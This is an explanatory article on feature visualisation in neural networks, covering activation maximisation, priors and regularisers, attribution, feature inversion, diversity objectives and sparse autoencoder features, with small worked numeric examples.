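# Visualising what neural networks have learned by optimising inputs and latent codes

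## Optimising an input while the network stays fixed

Feature visualisation is a way of studying a trained neural network by using optimisation to make an input, usually an image, that shows what a chosen part of the network responds to. The process typically starts from random noise and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels that strengthen the response, while the network stays fixed. People use the results to form guesses about what a network has learned, and occasionally to discover that it learned something they had not intended. The most common form of the method is activation maximisation, which increases one chosen number inside the network.

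An image network takes pixel values as input, and each layer computes a new set of numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. In a classifier, the last layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A neuron typically multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit). In a convolutional network, copies of a neuron apply the same small set of weights at different positions across the image, so they all respond to the same pattern. Together, these copies form a channel. The word "unit" can mean either a single neuron or a whole channel.

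What a unit responds to depends on its depth in the network. *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), describes the usual progression from edges and corners in the first layer, to shapes or components such as a door or a leaf in the middle layers, to whole buildings or trees in the last few layers.

During training, the backpropagation algorithm works backwards from the network's error to find the gradient with respect to the weights, a list of how fast the error would rise if each weight increased slightly. Training then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Activations also depend on the pixels, so the backward pass can continue to the image. Feature visualisation uses the resulting gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel and colour channel.

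Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives the image x. The problem is to find the x that maximises a(x), and the simplest way to attack it is to repeat one update:

x ← x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here ∂a(x)/∂x is the gradient with respect to the input and ε is the step size, a small number that the researcher chooses by trial. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the rule in this form and points out its close similarity to ordinary training. The difference is that the procedure updates the image while the weights stay fixed.

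### A unit with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x1 and x2, and the unit computes a(x) = ReLU(2x1 − x2). Wherever the activation is above zero, the gradient is (2, −1), so a step of size 0.1 adds 0.2 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.1 from the second. The left half of the table shows the plain update starting from (0.1, 0.1). In the right half, the image is rescaled to length 1 after every step, where length is the square root of x1² + x2².

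| Step | x, no constraint | a(x) | x, length fixed at 1 | a(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.707 |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.0) | 0.6 | (0.831, 0.556) | 1.106 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.1) | 1.1 | (0.914, 0.405) | 1.424 |
| Eventually | no end point | grows without limit | (0.894, −0.447) | 2.236 |

Without a constraint, no image maximises the unit's activation, because a more extreme image always produces a higher one. If the image's length is fixed at 1, the best image is the unit's own weights, (2, −1), scaled down to that length. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), the technical report that introduced activation maximisation, makes this point about first-layer units in general. The method is unnecessary for those units, because their weights can already be viewed as an image. Optimisation is useful in higher layers,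 where the weights connect to other units rather than to pixels.

Erhan and colleagues fixed the length of the image at the average length of the images in their dataset. Penalising the length instead has a similar effect. In the example, maximising 2x1 − x2 minus λ times the squared length gives (2, −1)/(2λ), which points the same way as the fixed-length solution and has a length that depends on λ. The negative second pixel is not necessarily a problem, because many networks take images with the average training image subtracted, so a negative value means "darker than average". When Erhan and colleagues restricted digit images to the range from 0 to 1, they got worse pictures.

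### Stopping, and stopping in the wrong place

The optimisation has no natural last step, so researchers must choose when to stop. Erhan and colleagues stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. Running a fixed number of steps is also common. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) used 1,000 steps for every image, across three convolutional networks and a vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another). *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, a study of model neurons fitted to retinal recordings, combined the two approaches. It used at least 100 steps and at most 1,000, stopping before the maximum if ten steps in a row met a test for convergence.

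The method guarantees at best a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve, because the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current image. A far better image may lie elsewhere. For example, suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(2x1 − x2) + ReLU(−x1), again with the length fixed at 1. From (0.1, 0.1), the ascent still ends at (0.894, −0.447) with an activation of 2.236. From (−0.1, 0.1), only the second term is active, so the gradient lowers x1 further and the ascent ends at (−1, 0), a local maximum with an activation of only 1.

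ReLU can also prevent the ascent from starting. In the original example, the image (0.1, 0.3) gives a total of −0.1, so the activation and gradient are both zero and the image never changes. Erhan and colleagues maximised the unit's total input, before any such nonlinearity, which avoids this problem for the chosen unit.

The usual remedy for local maxima is to run the optimisation from several starting points. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit on two kinds of small network, trained on either 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits or 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, even for units in the third layer. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for. With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, however, the optimisation no longer settled on a single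 pattern. Nguyen and colleagues report that different starts still often lead to similar images in large networks. They consider this a nuisance, because a unit may respond to several kinds of image and the repeated runs keep producing one of them.

### What else can take the place of the pixels, or of the unit

Plain gradient ascent on a modern network tends to produce unrecognisable noise that activates the unit strongly. Nearly all practical versions therefore add a prior, which is anything that steers the optimisation towards natural-looking images. Some priors are simple regularisers, meaning penalties or operations such as a slight blur that discourage noisy or extreme images, and others are whole neural networks.

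A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. The set of all images it can produce is the generator manifold. If a generator G feeds its image to the network under study, the activation becomes a(G(h)), where h is the code, and the same update applies with h in place of x. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator with a code of 4,096 numbers, whereas a 227 × 227 colour image has more than 150,000 pixel values. Optimising the code therefore searches fewer dimensions and can only return images on the generator manifold. Finding the code whose image comes closest to a given picture is a separate problem, called inversion. A diffusion model is another kind of generator, which starts with noise and removes it in many steps until an image remains.

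The optimisation can also target a direction in a layer's activations instead of a single unit. Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows one that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Images of such units are hard to interpret, however good the optimisation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, describes the sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a leading response to this problem. An SAE is a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is an SAE feature, and its strength in a given image has a gradient, like any other activation. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation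 to SAE features, starting from random noise.

### Attribution and dataset search

Attribution identifies which parts of an existing image mattered to the network's response, without changing the image. It is closely related to input optimisation, and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the image for both. Following the gradient step after step produced a picture of the class. Computing it once, at a particular photograph, and taking the absolute value of each entry produced a saliency map, in which bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the logit most. For the two-pixel unit and the image (0.5, 0.2), the saliency map is (2, 1), so a small change to the first pixel has twice the effect of the same change to the second.

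Attribution is quick because it needs only one backward pass, and it concerns a decision the network made about a real input. It can also be used to locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues combined saliency maps with a standard method for segmenting images by colour to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had never been given any information about object locations. Attribution cannot give a general account of a unit, because each map belongs to one image. Sharkey and colleagues also cite work that found that some gradient-based maps do not depend on the model at all.

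Instead of optimising an image, a researcher can run a large collection of images through the network and inspect the ones that activate the unit most, often the top nine. These are called the unit's dataset examples. Erhan and colleagues considered this method first, but noted that it is hard to decide how many images to keep and to work out what they have in common. Nguyen and colleagues add that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. The collection may also lack the most informative images, and the training set may not be available for a network that somebody else trained.

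Olah and colleagues give the main argument for optimisation, which is that it separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. Optimisation favours adding a branch to the image only if the branch raises the activation. It cannot, however, remove correlations that the network itself has learned. When Mordvintsev and colleagues optimised images for the class "dumbbell", the dumbbells had muscular arms attached, presumably because the training photographs seldom showed one without the other. The images misrepresent dumbbells, but they show that the network had learned to associate arms with the class, which photographs of weightlifters could not have established. Optimisation is also more flexible. Olah and colleagues mention using it to find how an image would have to differ for a second neuron to respond as well, or to follow a feature while the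 network trains.

Dataset examples are real data. They show variety without special effort and can cover the whole range of a unit's activations, whereas an optimised image normally shows one extreme. But they can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues report that people interpreted the same direction in BERT, a language model, in dramatically different ways depending on which dataset had supplied the examples. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that strong activations are rare, so a search that keeps every image above some threshold returns many that barely exceed it, and a slight change of threshold can replace much of the selection. They criticise optimisation for reaching high activations by moving away from natural images. Neither method can safely replace the other, and Olah and colleagues used dataset examples to check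 what their optimised images suggested.

### From preferred stimuli to DeepDream

Neuroscientists had the idea of finding a neuron's preferred stimulus long before deep networks existed. *The life of the cortical column* recounts how, in 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had spent hours showing spots of light to a cell in a cat's visual cortex without getting a response. As they slid a black dot into the instrument, the cell, in Hubel's words, "went off like a machine gun". Such cells turned out to prefer edges and bars at a particular angle. Searching for a neuron's preferred stimulus became a standard experiment, but *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) notes that it relied on intuition, earlier studies and luck.

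With an artificial network, the experimenter can compute the gradient instead of guessing. Erhan and colleagues did so in June 2009. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They knew from the labels which class each output unit represented, so they could generate an image of a chosen class. A blog post by Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced the technique to the general public in June 2015. They generated bananas from noise, and they also altered ordinary photographs to amplify whatever a whole layer responded to, until animals appeared in the clouds. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released the code as *DeepDream* on 1 July, and the images became known by that name. In 2017, Olah and colleagues made the approach more systematic by producing images for every channel of GoogLeNet,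 an ImageNet classifier.

Researchers have since applied the method to biological neurons. Xiao and Kreiman evaluated a system that finds images that strongly excite macaque neurons by pairing a generator with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient. Other groups fit a network to recorded neural responses, then use that network to optimise images. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* does this for cells in two macaque visual areas, optimising for both the most and the least exciting images.

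Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimised still images on a frozen model that predicts human brain scans. For a region that responds to faces, the images contained eyes, noses and jaw lines, even though the method used no generator that could have supplied them. The best image raised the predicted activity to 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face. These predictions were not tested in a scanner. The roughly fourfold gap suggests that, in general, the input that maximises a unit's activity can be quite unlike the inputs it ordinarily receives.

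## Choosing what to maximise

The activation a(x) in the update rule can be any number the network computes from the image, as long as it has a gradient. *Feature Visualization* lists five common choices. In the table, A[i, j, c] is the activation of channel c at row i and column j of a layer, and z_k is the logit of class k.

| Objective | Formula | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A[i, j, c] | The pattern that excites the channel at one place |
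| Channel | Sum of A[i, j, c] over all i, j | The pattern that excites the channel anywhere in the image |
| Layer (DeepDream) | Sum of A[i, j, c]² over all i, j, c | An exaggeration of whatever the layer already responds to |
| Class logit | z_k | What raises the score of class k |
| Class probability | exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j) | What separates class k from all the other classes |

### Neurons, channels and layers

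A neuron depends only on its receptive field, the region of the image that feeds into it, so the gradient is zero everywhere else and the rest of the image never changes. In a classifier that takes images 227 pixels wide, receptive fields are 11 pixels wide in the first layer and 163 pixels wide in the fifth convolutional layer (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014, *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*). The channel objective adds up the activations of the neuron's copies at every position, so the pattern tends to repeat across the image. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from this objective.

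The DeepDream objective behaves differently because it squares the activations. The gradient of A² is 2A · ∂A/∂x, so each unit influences the image in proportion to its current activation. A unit at 3 has three times the influence of a unit at 1, and its lead usually grows with each step. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, which can turn a cloud that looks slightly like a bird into a detailed bird. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting photograph. In their examples, horizons filled with towers and pagodas, and birds and insects appeared among leaves.

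*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) proposes an objective closely related to DeepDream's, called caricaturisation. It maximises the sum of A · A₀, where A₀ holds the activations of the original photograph, with negative values set to zero. For a layer that ends in ReLU, the first step goes in the same direction as DeepDream's. After that, the weights A₀ stay fixed, whereas DeepDream's weights change with the image. Both objectives give a rough idea of how abstract a layer's features are, but neither can show what a particular unit does, because every unit in the layer contributes.

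### Logits and probabilities

To make an image of a class, one can maximise the class's logit or its probability. The probability also rises when the other classes' logits fall, which may add nothing to the image that resembles the class. For example, if two classes both have logits of 0, each has a probability of 0.5. Raising the first logit to 2 increases the first class's probability to 0.88, but so does lowering the second logit to −2. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit for this reason. They also tried maximising the probability and found the results visually weak.

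There is a second possible explanation, which concerns the optimisation itself. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues compares three gradients, where p_k is the probability of class k:

- logit: ∂z_k/∂x
- log probability: ∂z_k/∂x − Σ_j p_j · ∂z_j/∂x
- probability: p_k · (∂z_k/∂x − Σ_j p_j · ∂z_j/∂x)

The gradients of the probability and the log probability point in the same direction and differ only by the factor p_k. In a classifier with 1,000 classes and roughly equal logits, p_k starts at about 0.001, so the probability's gradient is a thousand times smaller than the log probability's. A step size that suits the start will be far too large once p_k has grown. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this change in scale, rather than the rival classes, caused the poor images, and they report good results with the log probability.

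The evidence is mixed. *Feature Visualization* reports that a mathematically similar remedy did no better than raw probabilities, but that a strong generative prior solved the problem. The good results with the log probability also came from a system with a generator. The generator may account for most of the improvement, since it leaves the optimisation fewer ways to suppress the rival classes with meaningless patterns.

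Raising only the logit has its own drawback, because the image may excite a rival class just as strongly. The standard example is the hartebeest and the impala, two African antelopes. An image optimised for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" too, and the hartebeest logit may not be the highest. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, compared images for several such pairs. The impalas had longer horns and yellower coats than the hartebeests, as they did in the training photographs. The Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable in both the photographs and the optimised images. Maximising the probability instead produced distinct patterns for the two elephants, but the researchers could not yet interpret them.

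To compare two particular classes, the survey suggests raising one logit while lowering the other. Maximising the log probability does this when there are only two classes, because its gradient is then the difference between the two logits' gradients, multiplied by the other class's probability. Maximising the impala logit alone is better for showing which features the network associates with impalas, while maximising the difference between the impala and hartebeest logits is better for showing which features it uses to distinguish the two.

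### Matching a whole layer

Feature inversion does not try to push any activation up. It looks for an image that reproduces all the activations that a given photograph caused in one layer, in order to find out how much of the photograph they preserve. (Inverting a generator is a different task, because the unknown there is a latent code.) Mahendran and Vedaldi recorded a layer's activations Φ(x₀) for a photograph x₀. They then started from noise and minimised

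‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)

where R is a regulariser that penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

The two-pixel unit from the previous section, ReLU(2x1 − x2), shows what inversion can recover. The image (0.5, 0.2) gives an activation of 0.8, but so does every other image on the line 2x1 − x2 = 0.8, so the activation determines only the line. Adding a slight penalty on length would select an image close to the shortest one on the line, (0.32, −0.16), which has a darker second pixel than the original.

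Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every stage of an ImageNet classifier for 100 photographs outside its training set. Inverting the convolutional layers produced faithful copies that became fuzzier with depth. Inverting the fully connected layers near the end, where each neuron receives input from the whole image, produced a rearrangement of similar parts. In reconstructions from the deepest layers, one flamingo became several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes. These layers evidently preserve what is in the picture better than where it is. They also keep some information about images outside the classes the network was trained on, since an abstract pattern that belonged to none of them left recognisable traces.

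The numerical error is a poor guide to how much information a layer has lost. It measures the mismatch between the reconstruction's activations and the original image's, as a percentage of the typical distance between two photographs' activations. At Mahendran and Vedaldi's preferred settings, the error was 25.7% for the fifth convolutional layer and only 8.5% for the last layer, although the last layer's reconstructions had much less detail. A reconstruction from the last layer has to match only 1,000 numbers, and many different images can match them.

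The regulariser also affects how the images look. With a much weaker one, the activations still matched very accurately, but the images barely resembled natural ones. If the inversion is repeated from different starting noise, any details that vary between the results are ones the layer does not record. Details that stay the same are harder to interpret, because they could come from the regulariser, which was the same in every run.

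The same method can target part of a layer. The classifier's early layers had two separate groups of channels, which Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted one at a time. One group produced mainly blurry colour and the other mainly fine detail in brightness, although nobody had designed them to specialise this way.

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to turn activations back into images. This network recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers and even from the predicted class probabilities. It is much faster than optimisation but, as Mahendran and Vedaldi point out, may return an average of all the images that fit the activations. Optimisation returns one image at a time, so it is better for exploring how much the possible images differ.

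Other objectives match statistics of the activations and ignore their exact positions. *VITAL* (2025) selects reference photographs from the training set for the chosen unit, then optimises an image until the distribution of its activations in several layers matches that of the photographs. This ties the image to real data, but the result depends on which photographs the method selects, a weakness it shares with dataset examples.

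### One maximum shows one facet

A unit can respond to several kinds of input, which researchers call its facets. A dog classifier, for example, should recognise both a close-up of a face and a whole dog in profile. Ordinary activation maximisation tends to produce the same facet each time.

An image optimised for a class can also blend several facets of that class. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that some classes produced blobs of texture or off-centre fragments, and asked whether the method or the network was responsible. In five such classes, few of the training photographs showed the object in a standard view (2% for school buses and 3% for tabby cats). They moved those photographs into new classes, topped up all ten classes with altered copies, and trained a new network. The new school-bus class produced whole buses with wheels and windows, while the old one still produced fragments.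 The fragments seem to reflect the variety of photographs in a class. The test favoured this result, though, because the new bus class was built from perhaps 26 photographs and so had very little variety.

One way to show several facets is to optimise a batch of images together and reward them for being different. *Feature Visualization* does this with a Gram matrix, a table that records which channels are active in the same places. For one image, the entry for channels c and d is

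G[c, d] = Σ over all i, j of A[i, j, c] · A[i, j, d]

The diversity term is the negative of the sum of the cosine similarities between the matrices of every two images in the batch. Cosine similarity is 1 for matrices that are equal up to scale and 0 for matrices with nothing in common. The optimisation maximises this term together with the unit's activation.

Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. In image P, channel 1 is active on the left and channel 2 on the right, both at strength 1, so the Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Swapping the two sides leaves the matrix unchanged, so the term does not reward moving the same patterns around. In image Q, both channels are active on the left, so all four entries are 1 and the similarity to P falls to 0.71, which means the term rewards new combinations of patterns.

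*Feature Visualization* gives an example in which generating a diverse set of images changed the interpretation of a unit. The ordinary optimised image showed two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had a fur texture. Dataset examples broadly confirmed that the unit responded to this texture, and one of them was a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For a unit in a higher layer, the diverse images showed several types of ball.

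The term rewards difference, so it can add things that have nothing to do with the unit, such as stray eyes. A feature that appears in only one image of the batch is therefore weak evidence of what the unit responds to. The differences can also be unnatural. The ball images, for example, did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. There is also no principled way to decide how different the images should be or how to measure the difference. An older approach groups the training photographs first and starts one optimisation from the average of each group. This separates the facets more naturally, but only those that the photographs contain.

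### Polysemantic units and directions

Diverse images sometimes have no common theme. For the polysemantic unit mentioned earlier, the images showed cats, foxes and cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a similar unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, although cats and cars share no apparent property. The diversity term helps find such units, but it cannot separate their meanings, because the images all maximise the same number. *PURE* (2024) tries to separate them by examining which earlier units contributed each time the polysemantic unit responded.

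Another option is to maximise a weighted combination of channels instead of a single unit. The objective is v · A, where A contains the channels' activations and v contains one weight per channel, so v defines a direction in the space of activations. For example, maximising the sum of a channel for black-and-white images and one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the objective for a single channel.

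If single units had no special status, random directions would be just as easy to interpret. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that this was true of vision models. Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found that single units were interpretable more often than random directions. *Feature Visualization* agrees with the later result, but reports that random directions often seem interpretable too. Its examples were hand-picked, so they cannot show how often random directions are interpretable.

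Joint objectives, which target two units at once, run into a practical problem: the unit that is easier to activate takes over. When Nguyen and colleagues added the logits for "bell pepper" and "candle", they could get a bell pepper and no candle. They therefore subtracted a penalty for the gap between the two activations:

a₁(x) + a₂(x) − γ|a₁(x) − a₂(x)|

Maximising two units together sometimes produced hybrids, such as a bird with a gazelle's horns. Other pairs produced scenes that neither unit had produced alone. "American lobster" and "candle" gave people eating lobster from a plate, and "prison" and "candle" gave a prison at night. These images show which combinations activate both units, although the generator may have favoured familiar scenes.

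### Sparse autoencoder features as targets

Random directions are mostly a control, and combinations chosen by hand depend on the researcher's guesses. An SAE learns its directions from the data. In a typical design, the strength of feature k is ReLU(w_k · (e − b) + b_k), where e is the layer's activation vector and w_k, b and b_k are learned. Maximising this strength is much like maximising the activation along any other direction. But a well-trained SAE leaves most features at zero for any given image, so maximising the value before the ReLU is especially useful here.

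*SALVE* trained an SAE on the last pooled layer of ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier, and optimised an image for a feature associated with golf balls. Circular shapes emerged from the noise, followed by the dimpled texture. This is encouraging but not a hard test, because the feature was closely tied to one class, and optimising that class's logit might have given a similar image. A more informative feature, which no single class logit would have revealed, responded to towers in photographs of both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but had little effect on churches.

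Much other work on vision models illustrates SAE features with dataset examples. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), one feature responded mainly to gull-like birds and another to a head or throat marking found across many classes. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports interpretable features in the patch activations of vision transformers, and *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports them in several types of model, including diffusion models.

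A study from 2026 is much less favourable. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted an automatic test from language models. One model captions each cell of a 4 × 4 grid laid over the images. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images that excite a feature strongly, and proposes what the feature detects. It then uses that explanation to predict the activations for ten more images, half of them random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. The researchers tested three types of SAE on three vision models and three datasets. Averaging their results over the nine combinations for each type gives the following:

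| SAE type | Features active at once | Mean prediction score | Mean monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | 50% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

The monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. The matching-pursuit SAEs scored worst on it in all nine combinations, yet they had the highest average prediction score. A researcher would therefore choose a different SAE depending on which measure they used.

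The features may still be meaningful despite their low scores. Captions lose visual detail, and an SAE with half of its features active at once is not very sparse. Chiaburu and colleagues also trained on small patches, and they note that SAEs trained on whole-image activations had much higher monosemanticity scores in earlier work. They compared the model's scores with human judgements using two features and 14 usable images, and found a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

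The more important comparison is between SAE features and the single units they are supposed to improve on. Chiaburu and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, and the three studies they cite as favouring SAE features concern language or protein models. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, use SAEs on vision transformers but treat the results only as candidate features. They warn that a feature may change when the SAE is retrained, split into several related ones, or still mix unrelated things. Optimising an image for an SAE feature therefore requires checking whether a second SAE, trained on the same layer, contains a feature that produces a similar image, which is a check that single units do not need.

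## Why plain gradient ascent produces noise

Without a prior, gradient ascent produces noise. A typical example, from the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, is an image that a classifier labels "bell pepper". Most of this noise is high-frequency, meaning that colours change sharply from one pixel to the next. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) list two other common results, extreme pixel values and repeated motifs with no overall structure. Tuning the step size does not solve the problem. According to *Feature Visualization*, a long run tends to bring out some of what the unit detects, but the noise still dominates.

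The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with changes that people barely notice but that make a network misclassify them. Gradient ascent can produce both, and the main difference is the starting image. Raising the "ostrich" score of a school bus photograph can produce an image that still looks like a bus but that the network labels an ostrich. When the starting image is noise, the result still looks like noise, but the network labels it with high confidence.

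Small changes are enough because networks respond almost linearly to them and because an image has so many pixels. A 227 × 227 colour image has 154,587 values. If the gradient's entries have an average size of 0.01, moving every value by 0.01 in whichever direction increases the activation raises it by about 15, though no single change is visible. The unit does respond to the resulting pattern, but photographs rarely contain such patterns, so the image reveals little about what the unit normally does.

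### Why the patterns are so fine

Layers that shrink the image cause some of the noise. A strided convolution moves its window more than one pixel at a time. If the window is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel along a row falls inside two windows and the others fall inside one. If all the weights and incoming gradients are 1, the gradient along the row is 2, 1, 2, 1. In two dimensions, the gradient is a grid of 4s, 2s and 1s that resembles a checkerboard.

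Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window, so it passes the gradient to one position and gives the others zero. With 2 × 2 windows, three of every four positions receive no gradient. *Feature Visualization* says that nobody fully understands the noise, but identifies strided convolutions and pooling as an important source.

Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the noise may also come from a difference in how strongly filters respond to coarse and fine patterns. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge filters that respond to the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90 on ImageNet photographs, compared with 5.4 for the five that respond to the finest. A unit in the next layer may therefore need larger weights on the fine filters to give them a comparable influence. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights, so the ascent would change fine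 detail the most. They measured the activations but only inferred the difference in weights, so this remains a hypothesis.

### ReLUs that pass no gradient

Gradient ascent can also fail because ReLUs inside the network are off. Maximising the chosen unit's total input avoids the problem for that unit's own ReLU, but not for the thousands of ReLUs in earlier layers. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) demonstrates this with simple functions whose best image is entirely white. Pixels range from −1 (black) to 1 (white). If the function is the sum of ReLU(x) over all pixels, any pixel that starts below zero does not change.

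A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. This solves the simplest case, but a local maximum can remain. One example is the single-pixel objective L(x) + L(−0.2x), where L is a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1. A white pixel (x = 1) scores 0.98 and a black one (x = −1) scores 0.1. The gradient is 0.98 when x is above zero but −0.1 when it is below, so a pixel that starts slightly dark turns black.

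The remedy is to use a larger slope in the backward pass only. With a backward slope of 0.3, the gradient below zero becomes 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the pixel climbs to white. The function itself does not change. Linse and colleagues applied this method to the class logits of ResNet-18, using steps of equal length. The approximate mean activations were:

| Steps | Regulariser | Ordinary gradient | Modified gradient |
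|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | Weak blur and small rotations | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | None | 300 | 330 |
| 500 | Weak blur and small rotations | 100 | 130 |

The modified gradient helped in every case, but the regulariser made a much bigger difference after 500 steps. Much of the activation from plain ascent evidently depends on patterns that a slight blur or rotation destroys.

The backward slope needs tuning. Linse and colleagues used 0.075 for their example images. At 0.3, animal faces appeared in an image for the class "poncho", so a modified gradient can add content unrelated to the target.

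Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, softened both ReLU and max pooling in the backward pass, so that a ReLU that is only just off still passes some of the gradient. They started from photographs and took ten steps towards a chosen class. The ordinary gradient added mostly noise, while the softened one added recognisable features, such as an ostrich's neck and beak, without any smoothness penalty. They also treated the changes as attribution maps and measured how badly each map predicted the effect of altering the image. On ResNet-50, the mean error was 5.4 with the softened gradient and 29.5 with the ordinary one. This suggests that abrupt switching in ReLU and pooling layers contributes to the noise. But the photographs already contained natural shapes, so the experiment does not show that the method would work as well from random noise.

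### Penalties and operators

The most common way to suppress noise is to subtract a regulariser R(x) and maximise a(x) − R(x). The update becomes

x ← x + ε₁ · ∂a(x)/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R(x)/∂x

Alternatively, an operator r can replace the image with a slightly more regular version at each step:

x ← r(x) + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

Yosinski and colleagues instead apply r as an operator after adding the gradient. This is more flexible because r does not have to be the gradient of a penalty. For example, they clear clutter from the background by setting the faintest pixels to zero, which represents the average colour in their network. Zeroing too many pixels made the images harder to interpret.

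The norm penalty, R(x) = λ‖x‖², is the length penalty from the two-pixel example. Its gradient is 2λx, so each step shrinks every value by the same percentage. This prevents extreme pixel values but also reduces the contrast of genuine patterns. Yosinski and colleagues found that the optimisation fails if the penalty is too strong. The penalty does not specifically target fine noise, since a checkerboard and a smooth shape can have the same norm.

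Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. *SALVE* uses this version, where c is the colour channel, i the row and j the column:

TV(x) = Σ over c, i, j of √((x[c, i+1, j] − x[c, i, j])² + (x[c, i, j+1] − x[c, i, j])²)

For a single row of pixels, total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours. The row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 7, while 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. Penalising total variation therefore suppresses noise far more than a single edge. But fur and gravel consist of many small edges, so the penalty also removes real texture.

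Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. This removes fine noise but also softens edges and texture. The effect accumulates, since 25 blurs with a width of one pixel equal one blur with a width of five. Fine detail survives only if the gradient keeps restoring it.

A bilateral filter averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of a similar colour, which keeps the two sides of an edge separate. *Feature Visualization* describes this as a slight improvement on blurring. The filter still removes faint texture along with faint noise, because both have low contrast. Strong noise can survive because its sharp contrasts resemble edges.

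Another way to reduce the noise is to transform the image randomly before each gradient step, by shifting it a few pixels (called jitter), rotating it slightly or changing its scale. After a one-pixel shift, the gradient's checkerboard falls on different pixels, so it largely evens out over many steps. A shape many pixels wide hardly changes under the same shift. *Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a penalty on high frequencies.

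Transformations also remove information about exact position, angle and size. A rotation of 5 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels, which blurs fine detail near the border. Jitter has little effect when optimising a whole channel, but it spreads out the pattern for a single neuron at a fixed position.

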